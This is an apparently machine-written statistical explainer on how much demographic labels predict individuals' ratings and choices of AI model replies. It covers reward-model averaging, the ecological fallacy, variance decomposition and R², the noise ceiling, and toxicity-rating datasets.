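# How well demographic attributes predict an individual's preferences over AI model outputs

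## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn part of their behavior from human judgments. People called raters score a language model's replies or pick the one they like best, and developers then train the model to give more replies like the favored ones. Raters often disagree; for example, one may find a reply warm and another may find it preachy. Some of this disagreement may follow demographic attributes, which are recorded facts about a person's social position such as age, gender, ethnicity, education, nationality or religion. Developers who want an assistant to suit many kinds of people care how much of the disagreement does, because they often know which country a user lives in and little else.

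Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give "I'm struggling with a loss" as an example of a prompt that divides people. One possible reply wishes the user strength from their faith, while a secular one reminds the user that healing takes time. Zhang and colleagues imagine two user bases with different values, each preferring one of the replies, but people in the same user base can also disagree. Suppose one 34-year-old Brazilian woman picks the reply about faith because she prays every day. Another Brazilian woman of the same age picks the secular reply because she finds talk of faith from a machine intrusive, and a 34-year-old French woman agrees with her. Someone who knew only the three women's age, gender and country would probably have expected the two Brazilians to agree and the French woman to differ.

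### How people judge replies

A rating is a score that a rater gives to one text or one reply. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) offers a scale from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated replies by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores.

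Ratings capture how strongly someone likes a reply, and researchers can later turn them into rankings, but not the reverse. However, people use scales differently, so one rater's 70 may express as much approval as another's 90. Kirk and colleagues accept that ratings compare less well between people than rankings do. This is a problem for studies of group differences, because if one group tends to score everything high, its ratings will differ from another group's even where both would pick the same reply.

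A pairwise preference, the choice of the better of two replies to the same prompt, avoids this difficulty. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example from the PRISM data. A participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the participant preferred that answer. Most raters would presumably prefer it too, whatever their age or country, because it is correct, whereas the reply to a grieving user can't be checked against a right answer.

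Some interfaces let raters mark how much better one reply is than another, although developers often reduce this to a simple choice between the two before training. Zhang and colleagues showed raters four replies and asked for the best, which yields three pairwise preferences.

### How a reward model averages over raters

Raters can judge only a tiny share of the replies that a language model might give. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people prefer, and they use its scores in place of human judgments while training the assistant. The reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, r. In the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two replies' numbers sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

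P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If 70 of 100 raters pick the secular reply over the one about faith, training pushes the gap between the scores toward 0.85, where the formula gives 70%. The gap would be the same whether every rater would pick the secular reply seven times out of ten, or 70 raters always want it and 30 always want the other. The reward model cannot separate these cases because its input does not include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information "hidden context" in *Distributional Preference Learning*. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard method in effect treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

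When there are more than two replies, the averaging amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, training on pooled preferences ranks replies by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a reply wins against another reply from the set. Suppose that a third reply to the grieving user mentions both faith and time, and that 100 raters have these preferences:

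| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | secular | mixed | faith |
| 40 | faith | mixed | secular |
| 15 | mixed | secular | faith |

Of the 100 raters, 60 prefer the mixed reply to the one about faith and 55 prefer it to the secular one, an average of 57.5%. The secular reply averages 52.5% and the reply about faith 40%. The mixed reply therefore wins, although 85 raters would have preferred a different one. Halpern and colleagues say the rule generally tends to favor broadly acceptable replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others reject.

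### Why developers adapt a model to a group

Besides making replies bland, averaging can seriously harm users in the minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who depend on the grant.

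A developer could instead learn each user's preferences from that user's own choices. This takes time because a new user has made no choices yet. Even research data contain few choices per person; the median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, according to Zhang and colleagues. Adapting to a group is easier because the developer can pool the judgments of thousands of people in one country and apply the result to a new user there before the first message. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, use the term group alignment for adapting a model so that its replies reflect a demographic group's opinions, values and preferences.

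Demographic prompting requires no training. The developer gives the model a profile of the user, such as their age, education, region and occupation, and expects it to adapt its replies. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant approach to adapting models to individual users.

Both methods assume that people who share a profile want roughly the same thing. This is plausible for information about the Pell Grant, because whether a student needs it depends largely on family income. It is less obvious that being Brazilian determines whether a grieving person wants to hear about faith.

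### Demographic attributes and attitude variables

A demographic attribute describes a person's position in society, such as being 34, living in Brazil or having a university degree. An attitude variable records an opinion or a value, such as how liberal or conservative someone considers themselves. Researchers often list political ideology alongside age and gender, but it is an attitude variable. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) names attitudes, moral values, cognitive biases and psychological traits as influences on raters beyond their demographics. The PRISM survey also separates demographics from attitudes. One part asks for facts such as age, education, ethnicity, religious affiliation and country of birth. In other parts, participants describe their values in their own words and score how much they care about, for example, factual or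 creative replies.

Studies that mix demographics with attitudes are hard to interpret, because an attitude is much closer to the judgment it is supposed to predict. Asking people whether they are conservative and then how they like a reply about abortion is close to asking the same question twice. If a study combines age, gender and ideology and reports that "demographics" account for a tenth of the variation in ratings, nearly all of that tenth could come from ideology, with age and gender contributing almost nothing.

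Demographic attributes and attitudes are also correlated. If older people in a sample are more conservative, and conservatives dislike a certain reply, age will predict the rating when researchers leave ideology out of the analysis, but may seem to predict nothing once they include it. Both analyses are valid, but a reader who compares their results without noticing this difference will think the studies disagree.

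Religious affiliation is a demographic attribute, while the strength of a person's belief is closer to an attitude. The two Brazilian women might both have ticked "Catholic" even if one believed more strongly than the other.

### Whether groups differ and whether a label predicts

Asking whether groups differ on average is different from asking whether knowing someone's group helps predict what that person will choose, though people often confuse the two. Groups can differ clearly even when group membership predicts little about an individual's choices.

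Suppose, for example, that 60% of Brazilians and 40% of French people prefer the reply about faith to the secular one. A survey of several thousand people would establish that gap beyond reasonable doubt. Yet someone who guessed each person's choice from their country would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Sharing a country would hardly make two people more likely to agree, since two Brazilians picked at random would agree 52% of the time, and a Brazilian and a French person 48% of the time. If the sample held equal numbers from each country, country would account for 4% of the spread in judgments. The share of the spread that a predictor accounts for is called variance explained, or R².

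A larger survey would make researchers more certain that the gap exists, but the guesses would still be right 60% of the time. A result can therefore be highly statistically significant and still be nearly useless for predicting what one person wants. The gap may still matter to a company that must choose a single default reply for all of Brazil, since the reply about faith would please 60% of users there and the secular one 40%.

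Averages can also hide differences between the members of a group. If half of a group rates a reply 1 out of 5 and the other half rates it 5, the group's average is 3. A model that predicted 3 for everyone would match the group's average exactly but be wrong about every member. Zhong and colleagues raise this concern about studies that test only whether a model's answers match group averages.

### The ecological fallacy

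Social scientists have a name for the error of inferring how an individual behaves from how that person's group behaves on average: the ecological fallacy. "Ecological" here refers to data about groups or areas instead of persons. The best-known demonstration dates from 1950, when the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, examined birthplace and illiteracy in the US census of 1930. The counts for people aged ten and over, in thousands, were:

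| | Born abroad | Born in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Illiterate | 1,304 | 2,614 |
| Literate | 11,913 | 81,441 |
| Share illiterate | 9.9% | 3.1% |

Immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy, on a scale from −1 to 1, was .118. Robinson then repeated the calculation with areas in place of people, correlating the percentage of immigrants in each area with the percentage of illiterates. Across states the correlation was −.526, and across the nine large divisions that the Census Bureau uses it was −.619. Someone who had only the figures for areas would have concluded that immigrants read better than the native-born. The sign flipped because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. (Researchers found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure is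 −.46, so the reversal stands.)

The figures for areas could not have settled the matter. If 10% of a state's people are immigrants and 5% are illiterate, every illiterate person might be an immigrant, or none might be. Robinson expressed the relation in an equation:

r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here r_e is the correlation across areas, r is the correlation across all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within the same area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two traits cluster by area. Robinson showed that under ordinary conditions r_e is larger in magnitude than r and tends to grow as small areas merge into bigger ones. In his other example, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203 across individuals, .773 across states and .946 across divisions. The same caution applies to strong correlations between national averages, since a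 country is a very large group.

Birthplace made a real difference to illiteracy, but nine in ten immigrants could read, and two thirds of the people who could not were born in the US. The best guess about any one person, immigrant or not, was "can read". The correlation of .118 means that birthplace explained about 1.4% of the variance in illiteracy.

Robinson popularized the idea but was not the first to state it. The blog post *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the idea to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and its name to Selvin in 1958.

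The error also has a simpler form than the one in Robinson's example. The textbook supplement *Appendix F* illustrates it with someone who learns that most people like Star Wars and concludes that Sally likes it. A developer who gives every Brazilian the reply about faith because most Brazilians prefer it reasons the same way. Robinson's version would be to find that such replies get higher average ratings in more religious countries, and to infer that more religious raters rate them higher.

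Orlikowski and colleagues, who apply the fallacy to raters, point out that group attributes can still serve as base rates. When a developer knows nothing else about a user, the group's average is a sensible first guess, and researchers can measure how much it improves on a guess made without the label.

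## How to measure what a group label tells about one person

Suppose a Brazilian rater gives a reply about faith 82 out of 100. The reply may be well written and liked by most people. Brazilians may score most replies generously, or this rater may. Brazilians may especially like talk of faith, or she may like it for her own reasons. She might also have given the same reply 86 on another day. To find out how well the label "Brazilian" predicts her scores, researchers have to separate these influences.

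### The parts of a rating

The standard method treats a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item + group + person within group + group-by-item interaction + person-by-item interaction + noise

An item is the text or reply that the rater judges. Suppose a Brazilian woman gives a reply a score of 82. That score might start from an overall mean of 60, with 8 points added because most people like this reply, 3 because Brazilians are generous raters and 2 because she is more generous than most Brazilians. It might be another 4 points higher because Brazilians especially like this reply and 9 higher because of her own liking for it, but 4 lower because she is in a passing bad mood.

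Nobody can read these numbers off a single rating. With enough ratings, however, researchers can estimate how much each part varies. They measure this by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings as a whole. The shares in this table are invented:

| Part | What it means | Share of variance | Data needed to estimate it |
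|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Nearly everyone likes some replies more than others | 30% | Several raters per item |
| Group | One group scores everything higher | 4% | Many raters from each group |
| Person within group | One rater scores everything higher than other members of the group | 16% | Several items per rater |
| Group-by-item | A group likes a particular reply more than its general generosity would suggest | 1% | Several members of each group judging the same item |
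| Person-by-item | A rater likes a particular reply more than the other parts would suggest | 24% | The same rater judging the same item at least twice |
| Noise | The same rater scores the same reply differently on different occasions | 25% | The same rater judging the same item at least twice |

The overall mean is the same for every rating and so adds no variance.

Educational testers call this approach generalizability theory. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to student writing, with variance components for students, tasks, raters and their interactions. Testers can use these components to calculate how reliable an average score would be with more tasks or more raters. With two tasks and two raters, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. Testers mostly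 treat differences between raters as error because they want to know how well the student writes, whereas preference researchers want to explain those differences.

Few datasets meet all the requirements in the table. The number of people in each group matters more than the number of ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analyzed about 100,000 judgments of whether a chatbot conversation was safe, but only 10 of the 252 raters identified as Indigenous. The average of those ten people's judgments may reflect their personal habits as much as anything that Indigenous people share, however many conversations they judged.

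The same data are much better suited to finding group-by-item interactions, meaning differences between groups that vary from one conversation to another, because 60 to 104 people judged each conversation. In one conversation, a user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Among Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Across all conversations, however, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race alone after holding the raters' other attributes constant.

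In the PRISM data, participants wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same reply. Researchers can still compare people's preferences by measuring features of the replies, such as length, and testing whether some people or groups favor a feature more than others do. This method misses any difference in taste that the chosen features don't capture.

Repeated judgments of the same item are even rarer. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, participants judged artworks and faces in two sessions, so the researchers could separate lasting personal taste from noise. When each rater sees each item only once, a strong personal liking and a careless click can't be told apart, and both count as unexplained variation.

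### R² and the intraclass correlation

R² is the fraction by which a predictor shrinks the average squared error of the best guesses. Models that estimate the parts of a rating have two versions of it, because they contain two kinds of effects. Fixed effects are average differences that the researcher specifies, such as the gap between men and women. Random effects give each rater or item its own level without explaining why the levels differ. If F is the variance due to fixed effects, A the variance due to random effects and E the remaining variance, the definitions in Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, amount to:

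marginal R² = F / (F + A + E)

conditional R² = (F + A) / (F + A + E)

In the invented example, a model with group as its only fixed effect and a random intercept for each rater and each item has a marginal R² of 4%. Its conditional R² is 50%, because it also counts the 16% from differences between raters and the 30% from differences between items. Mistaking the conditional figure for the influence of the group label would overstate that influence more than twelvefold.

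Homan and colleagues' models show how marginal and conditional R² can differ. A model with only separate levels for each rater and conversation had a marginal R² of 0 and a conditional R² of 0.588. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised the marginal R² to 0.281 but the conditional R² only to 0.604. The added variables mostly accounted for variance that the rater and conversation levels had already captured. The 28% is also not purely demographic, because ratings differed most by collection phase, and the third phase used different conversations from the first two.

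Marginal R² can also understate a label's effect, because researchers often model group-by-item interactions as random effects, which count toward conditional R² but not marginal R². Homan and colleagues describe a term that lets the effect of race differ between conversations, but they leave it out of the models they report. Some of those models let the effect of race depend on how harmful an expert judged the conversation to be, which captures part of the interaction.

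The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that belongs to one grouping factor, such as the item or the rater. It is also the expected correlation between two ratings that share that factor. Nakagawa and colleagues give two versions, which differ in whether the total includes variance from fixed effects. In the invented example, two raters from different groups who score the same replies would correlate at 0.30, because they share only the item effect. Two raters from the same group would correlate at 0.35. Sharing a group therefore makes raters' scores slightly more alike, but most of their agreement comes from the replies.

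When predictors overlap, their separate R² values cannot be added to get the variance they explain together. Suppose age alone explains 3% of the variance, ideology alone 8%, and the two together 9%. Age then adds only 1 percentage point to what ideology explains. *partR2*, which presents software for such calculations, calls this unique contribution part R².

R² also rises as researchers add labels, even useless ones. If they assigned 20 random labels to each of 200 raters, the labels would on average "explain" about 10% of the variance in the raters' average scores. Researchers can detect this by testing the model on raters whose data weren't used to fit it.

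### A gap between two groups in ratings

Researchers commonly report a difference between groups as a standardized gap, d. This is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, which is the typical distance of a member from the group's average. For two groups of equal size, d converts directly into R². Measured in within-group standard deviations, each group's average lies d/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between the groups is d²/4. The variance within them is 1. Hence:

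R² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1) = d² / (d² + 4)

A gap of d = 0.2 gives an R² of 1%, and d = 0.5 gives about 6%. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 within each group, these gaps are 5 and 12.5 points. A 12.5-point difference between older and younger raters would be easy to see in a chart of averages, but knowing a rater's age group would reduce the typical error of a guess only from 25.8 points to 25. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group 64% of the time when d is 0.5 and 56% of the time when d is 0.2.

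R² also depends on each group's share of the sample. If one of two groups makes up only a tenth of the sample, a gap of d = 0.5 explains 2.2% of the variance, compared with 6% when the groups are equal in size, because most people are in the same group and the label seldom distinguishes them. Two studies can therefore find the same gap between, for example, Black and White raters and report quite different values of R².

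### Why choices between replies behave differently

A group's habit of scoring everything high can raise R² in ratings, but this leniency disappears when the same person compares two replies. If a rater adds 10 points to every score, both replies gain 10 points and the gap between them stays the same. In terms of the parts of a rating, the difference between one person's scores for replies A and B is:

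difference = (item A − item B) + (group-by-item A − group-by-item B) + (person-by-item A − person-by-item B) + (noise A − noise B)

When a person chooses between two replies, the overall mean, the group part and the person part cancel. A group label can help predict the choice only through the group-by-item interaction, where the group likes one of the replies more than expected from how generously it usually rates replies.

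In the invented example, the group label accounts for 7% of the disagreement when raters score a single reply, but 2% when the same raters, with the same tastes, compare two replies. For a single reply, the item part is the same for every rater, and the other parts make up 70 of the original 100 units of variance. The group and group-by-item parts supply 5 of those 70. For a comparison, the parts that remain each count twice, once for each reply, and the group-by-item part supplies 2 of the resulting 100 units.

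Raters can differ in how widely they spread their scores, as well as in whether they score everything higher by a fixed amount. One rater may spread scores from 5 to 95 while another stays between 40 and 60. Subtracting one score from another does not remove this difference, since the first rater's gaps will be larger. But if both put reply A above reply B, they make the same choice. A direct choice is therefore less sensitive to scoring habits than a rating or a difference between two ratings.

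*Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of creative decisions in teams, shows how much raters can differ in strictness. Its raters scored 148 submissions, with the strictest averaging 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, was close to zero because it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. Yet the raters' scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55, so they ranked the submissions somewhat similarly. If the strict raters had come from one country and the lenient ones from another, nationality would seem to explain much of the difference in their scores.

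Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, removed differences in how leniently people rate from the PRISM data by comparing each reply only with the other replies that the same person had rated for the same prompt. Using a participant's other conversations to learn how much they rewarded features such as length made predicted ratings for a new conversation slightly more accurate, but did not detectably improve predictions of which reply they would score higher. Studies that report only the error in predicted ratings may therefore overstate how useful personal information is for choosing a reply.

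If two groups give the same average rating, that is weak evidence that they want the same replies, because averaging can hide interactions that matter for choices. If Brazilians like replies about faith more than French people do, but like secular ones less, the two countries may give the same average rating. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) found something similar in a study of AI judges. The judging method and the software around the judge did not appear to interact in their effect on the average odds implied by the verdicts (the interaction accounted for 0.0% of the variance), but the verdicts on individual submissions changed.

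### What a label adds to a guess about a choice

R² works for choices as it does for ratings, with reply A scored as 1 and reply B as 0. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 45% of the second prefer reply A. Overall, 52.5% prefer it, so the total variance is 0.525 × 0.475, or 0.249. Each group is 7.5 percentage points from the overall figure, so the variance between groups is 0.075², or 0.0056. The group label explains 0.0056/0.249, or 2.3%, of the variance.

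Without the label, the best strategy is to always guess A, which is right 52.5% of the time. With the label, it is to guess A for the first group, which is right 60% of the time, and B for the second, which is right 55% of the time. This raises overall accuracy to 57.5%, so more than four guesses in ten are still wrong. A gain of five percentage points may sound more useful than 2.3% of the variance, but both figures describe the same label.

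Accuracy can also miss information in a label when the best guess stays the same. Suppose instead that 70% of the first group and 55% of the second prefer A. The gap is again 15 percentage points, and the label explains 2.4% of the variance. But the best guess is now A for everyone, so the label does not improve accuracy. It only shows that the guess is more likely to be right for the first group.

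*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to measure how much knowing something about a rater improves predictions of their ratings. The researchers train one language model to predict ratings from the item alone and a second to predict them from the item plus some information about the rater. That information can be a demographic profile, some of the rater's earlier ratings, or a value profile, which is a short written description of the rater's values inferred from those ratings. Both models then assign probabilities to the possible ratings from people who were not in the training data. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual rating, so a confident wrong prediction incurs a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. A model's loss is its average penalty, and the usable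 information about the rater is the first model's loss minus the second's.

In the example with 60% and 45%, a model without the label should give A a probability of 52.5% every time. Its average loss is 0.998 bits, almost the 1 bit of a fair coin toss. The label lowers the average loss by 0.016 bits, to 0.982. In the example with 70% and 55%, the label lowers the average loss by 0.017 bits, even though it did not improve accuracy.

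This measure has several advantages over R². Because Sorensen and colleagues test on new raters, labels that fit the training sample by luck don't raise the score. The model can also learn group-by-item interactions, since its input includes both the text and the rater's attributes. And the measure can score a list of demographic attributes, a set of past ratings and a paragraph about someone's values in the same unit. But the result depends on the model, and a weak model, or one with too few training examples, may fail to use available information. When Sorensen and colleagues apply the measure to ratings, predicting a rater's leniency also raises the score, as it does with R².

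### The noise ceiling

If people do not repeat their own judgments, no predictor can be right every time. The best result any predictor could reach is called the noise ceiling. For ratings, researchers can estimate it by asking the same people to rate the same items twice. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, even perfect knowledge of each rater's lasting opinions would explain only half of the variance in a single set. A label that explained 2% of the total variance would then explain 4% of the predictable variance.

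Comparing people's agreement with themselves to their agreement with others also gives a rough idea of how much judgments could vary with personal taste. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, participants rated photographs of faces twice. When they judged the gender of unfamiliar faces, their first and second ratings correlated at 0.87 and different people's ratings at 0.79, so the raters shared almost everything that was stable in these judgments. For how dominant a face looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37. People were less consistent with themselves on dominance, but they also differed from one another in ways that lasted from one round to the next. Learning about individuals or groups can help a developer only where such lasting differences exist.

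For choices between two replies, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is higher than the rate at which people repeat their own choices. Suppose everyone picks their favored reply nine times out of ten. Two choices by the same person will match 82% of the time (81% both the favored reply, 1% both the other), but a predictor that always names the favored reply will be right 90% of the time. Using self-consistency directly as the ceiling therefore gives a conservative estimate. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way, with a figure of 68.8% for people's favorite among four models.

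Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that the text and the rater's recorded characteristics together left 25% to 70% of the variance in ratings unexplained. Some of this remainder is surely noise rather than individual taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for PRISM participants who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

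Ghafouri and colleagues think that the first participant had no real preference about a routine greeting. The second may have had reasons for both scores, since a neutral answer can seem balanced at one moment and evasive the next. Raters may also interpret the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could answer consistently on a retest, so their disagreement would look like a difference in taste even if they would agree under clearer instructions.

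A person's preferences can also depend on the situation. Chen and colleagues found that some participants consistently rewarded long replies more than others did, but how much each participant rewarded length also changed between conversations. For most of the twelve features they studied, this variation between conversations was at least as large as the stable differences between people.

Researchers must also decide whether leniency counts as taste. A person who scores everything high may enjoy everything or may just use the top of the scale. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* leaves leniency out of its estimates of personal taste because of this ambiguity. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, personal taste made up 59% to 75% of the stable variance, depending on the type of voice, when the researchers left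 leniency out, and 80% to 90% when they included it. The lower figures are the relevant ones for predicting which of two replies someone will choose, because leniency affects both replies' scores equally.

### When a small share of the variance matters

The psychologist Robert Abelson (1985), in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*, argued that an important cause can have a tiny R². He asked how much of the variance in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat comes from differences in skill. Players' batting averages, the share of turns in which they get a hit, center on about .270 with a standard deviation of about .025. The variance due to skill is .025², or .000625, and the total variance is .270 × .730, or .197, so skill explains about 0.3% of the variance. Abelson put the question to faculty and graduate students in Yale's psychology department, and the median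 of their 61 guesses was 25%.

Skill clearly matters in baseball because, Abelson argues, its effects add up. A player bats hundreds of times in a season, and a team with many good hitters is more likely to get several hits in a row and score. Abelson concluded that researchers should not dismiss a very small R² if they are confident the effect is real and if it has many chances to accumulate.

R² can also be small because an outcome is rare. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained* cites a 1990 calculation by Rosenthal in which aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack by about half but explained only 0.11% of the variance. In an unpublished 1986 reply to Abelson, the biostatistician James Hanley supposed that 9% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer. Smoking would then explain 3.4% of the variance. Group membership would explain the same share if a chatbot reply deeply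 offended 9% of one group and 1% of another. A developer would still want to know that one group was nine times as likely to be deeply offended, even though 91% of that group was not.

The argument that small effects accumulate applies well to a company that serves many people. In the example with 60% and 45%, using the group label raises the share of users who get the reply they prefer from 52.5% to 57.5%. Over a million choices, that is 50,000 more preferred replies. This benefit doesn't settle whether the company should collect the label.

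The argument works less well for a single user. Hanley gave a formula for how R² grows when researchers average a batter's results over m turns at bat:

R² = B / (B + E/m)

B is the variance between batters and E the variance from one turn to the next. As m grows, E/m shrinks toward zero. After 400 turns, skill explains about 55% of the variance in players' results, and with enough turns it would explain nearly all of it. This works because skill belongs to the individual batter. A demographic label belongs to a whole group, and more observations of one person do not make that person more typical of the group. The formula for a label therefore needs another term:

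R² = G / (G + P + E/m)

G is the variance between groups, and P is the variance between people within a group. P does not shrink as each person makes more choices.

Suppose the two groups repeatedly face the same kind of choice, such as between a reply that mentions faith and one that doesn't. On average, the first group chooses the reply that mentions faith 60% of the time and the second 45%, but within each group, individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The label explains 2.3% of the variance in a single choice, 8.5% of the variance in people's averages over ten choices, and 11.8% over a hundred, approaching a limit of 12.3% as the number of choices grows.

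If people's rates follow a bell curve, about 31% of the first group would choose the secular reply more often than not, and about 40% of the second group would usually choose the one about faith. A developer who chose replies by group label would give roughly 35% of users the kind they usually like less, compared with 45% if everyone got the reply about faith. But the errors would also add up, because they would affect the same people every time.

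## Demographics and ratings of harmful or offensive text

Much of the research on raters' backgrounds concerns toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies. A rater's general strictness matters here because developers usually collect safety ratings to learn whether a reply is acceptable at all, whereas strictness cancels out when a person chooses between two replies. If one group finds everything slightly more offensive than another, a filter trained on the first group's ratings will block more.

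Most of these datasets date from before 2025, and some are older than ChatGPT. Their findings about people do not depend on how capable language models were at the time. But the rated texts are mostly social media posts and replies from chatbots that people were trying to provoke, and they are often cruder than what a current assistant would say to an ordinary user.

### Ten datasets compared

Hu and Collier gathered ten datasets that include each rater's individual scores and some facts about the rater. For each dataset, they fitted a linear regression with the rater's characteristics as fixed effects and a random intercept for each text. The marginal R² is therefore the share of variance explained by the characteristics, and the difference between the conditional and marginal R² is the share explained by the text. When they also added a random intercept for each rater, the estimates for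 the characteristics barely changed.

| What raters judged | What the dataset records about raters | Variance explained by rater characteristics | Variance explained by the text | Characteristics' share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of posts from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Demographics, attitudes, behavior | 10.6% | 24% | 14% |
| Social acceptability of actions described on Reddit | Demographics | 9.7% | 34% | 15% |
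| Irony in replies on Twitter and Reddit | Demographics | 9.1% | 20% | 11% |
| Toxicity of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.5% | 57% | 10% |
| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 3.6% | 29% | 5% |
| Social bias in online posts | Demographics | 3.1% | 73% | 11% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | Demographics | 2.9% | 29% | 4% |
| Toxicity of tweets, volunteers from 87 countries | Demographics | 1.7% | 42% | 3% |
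| Politeness of emails | Demographics | 1.4% | 44% | 3% |
| Social acceptability of actions, volunteers from 87 countries | Demographics | 0.5% | 51% | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. It divides the characteristics' share by the total minus the text's share, because differences between texts can't explain why people disagree about the same text.

Hu and Collier report that rater characteristics explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance in ratings, although their table also includes a figure of 0.5%. The 10.6% reflects more than demographics because that dataset also records attitudes (such as political leaning and whether the rater considers toxic posts a problem) and behavior (such as which kinds of websites the rater uses). In the three datasets about offensive, toxic or biased text that record only demographics, the figures are 2.9%, 1.7% and 3.1%. By comparison,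 a mix of demographics, attitudes and behavior explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012.

The text explained more of the variance in ratings than the rater's characteristics did in every dataset, from about twice as much for irony to about a hundred times as much for the volunteers' judgments of acceptable actions. When the text explains nearly all the variance, rater characteristics can have a small R² but still explain a larger share of the disagreement about the same text. For ratings of social bias, they explained 3.1% of the total variance but 11% of the disagreement about any one post. Even by this second measure, at least 85% of the disagreement in each dataset was either noise or disagreement between people the regression could not tell apart.

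To see which characteristics mattered, Hu and Collier removed them from the regression one at a time and recorded how far R² fell. In the dataset with the highest R², removing race lowered it by 2.4 percentage points and removing LGBTQ status by 1.9, while removing gender or age lowered it by about 0.4. For the politeness of emails, removing age lowered R² by 1.9 points and removing gender by less than 0.1. For one set of toxicity ratings of tweets, removing gender reduced it the most, by 1.8 points. These figures are rough, since they appear to come from samples of 600 instances that Hu and Collier drew for a test of language models (in which adding rater profiles to the prompt helped only modestly). In one such sample, the characteristics explained 20% of the variance, compared with 10.6% in the full dataset. Even so, no single attribute mattered most in all three datasets.

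### What the regression leaves out

The regression estimates a single effect for each characteristic across all texts, with no group-by-item interactions. It can therefore understate how well a demographic label predicts ratings, because a group that is stricter about some texts and more lenient about others may look average overall.

Hu and Collier's regression also leaves out combinations of attributes, such as being both Black and a woman, which is partly why they call it a weak baseline. Their figures are therefore best read as estimates of how much general strictness varies with a rater's background. They are of little use for predicting which of two replies someone would choose, because that depends on the interactions the regression omits.

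### Detectable differences and small shares

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 45,000 judgments from nearly 1,500 people on four tasks. Their dataset, POPQUORN, records each person's gender, race, age, occupation and education. They found that people's backgrounds influenced their judgments across the tasks. They argue that in the more subjective tasks, these differences reflect valid views rather than mistakes.

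The ratings of Reddit comments and emails in Hu and Collier's table come from POPQUORN. Raters' backgrounds explained 2.9% of the variance in the Reddit ratings and 1.4% in the email ratings. These low percentages are consistent with the group differences Pei and Jurgens reported, because the dataset contains about 13,000 ratings of offensiveness and 25,000 of politeness, enough to detect small differences reliably.

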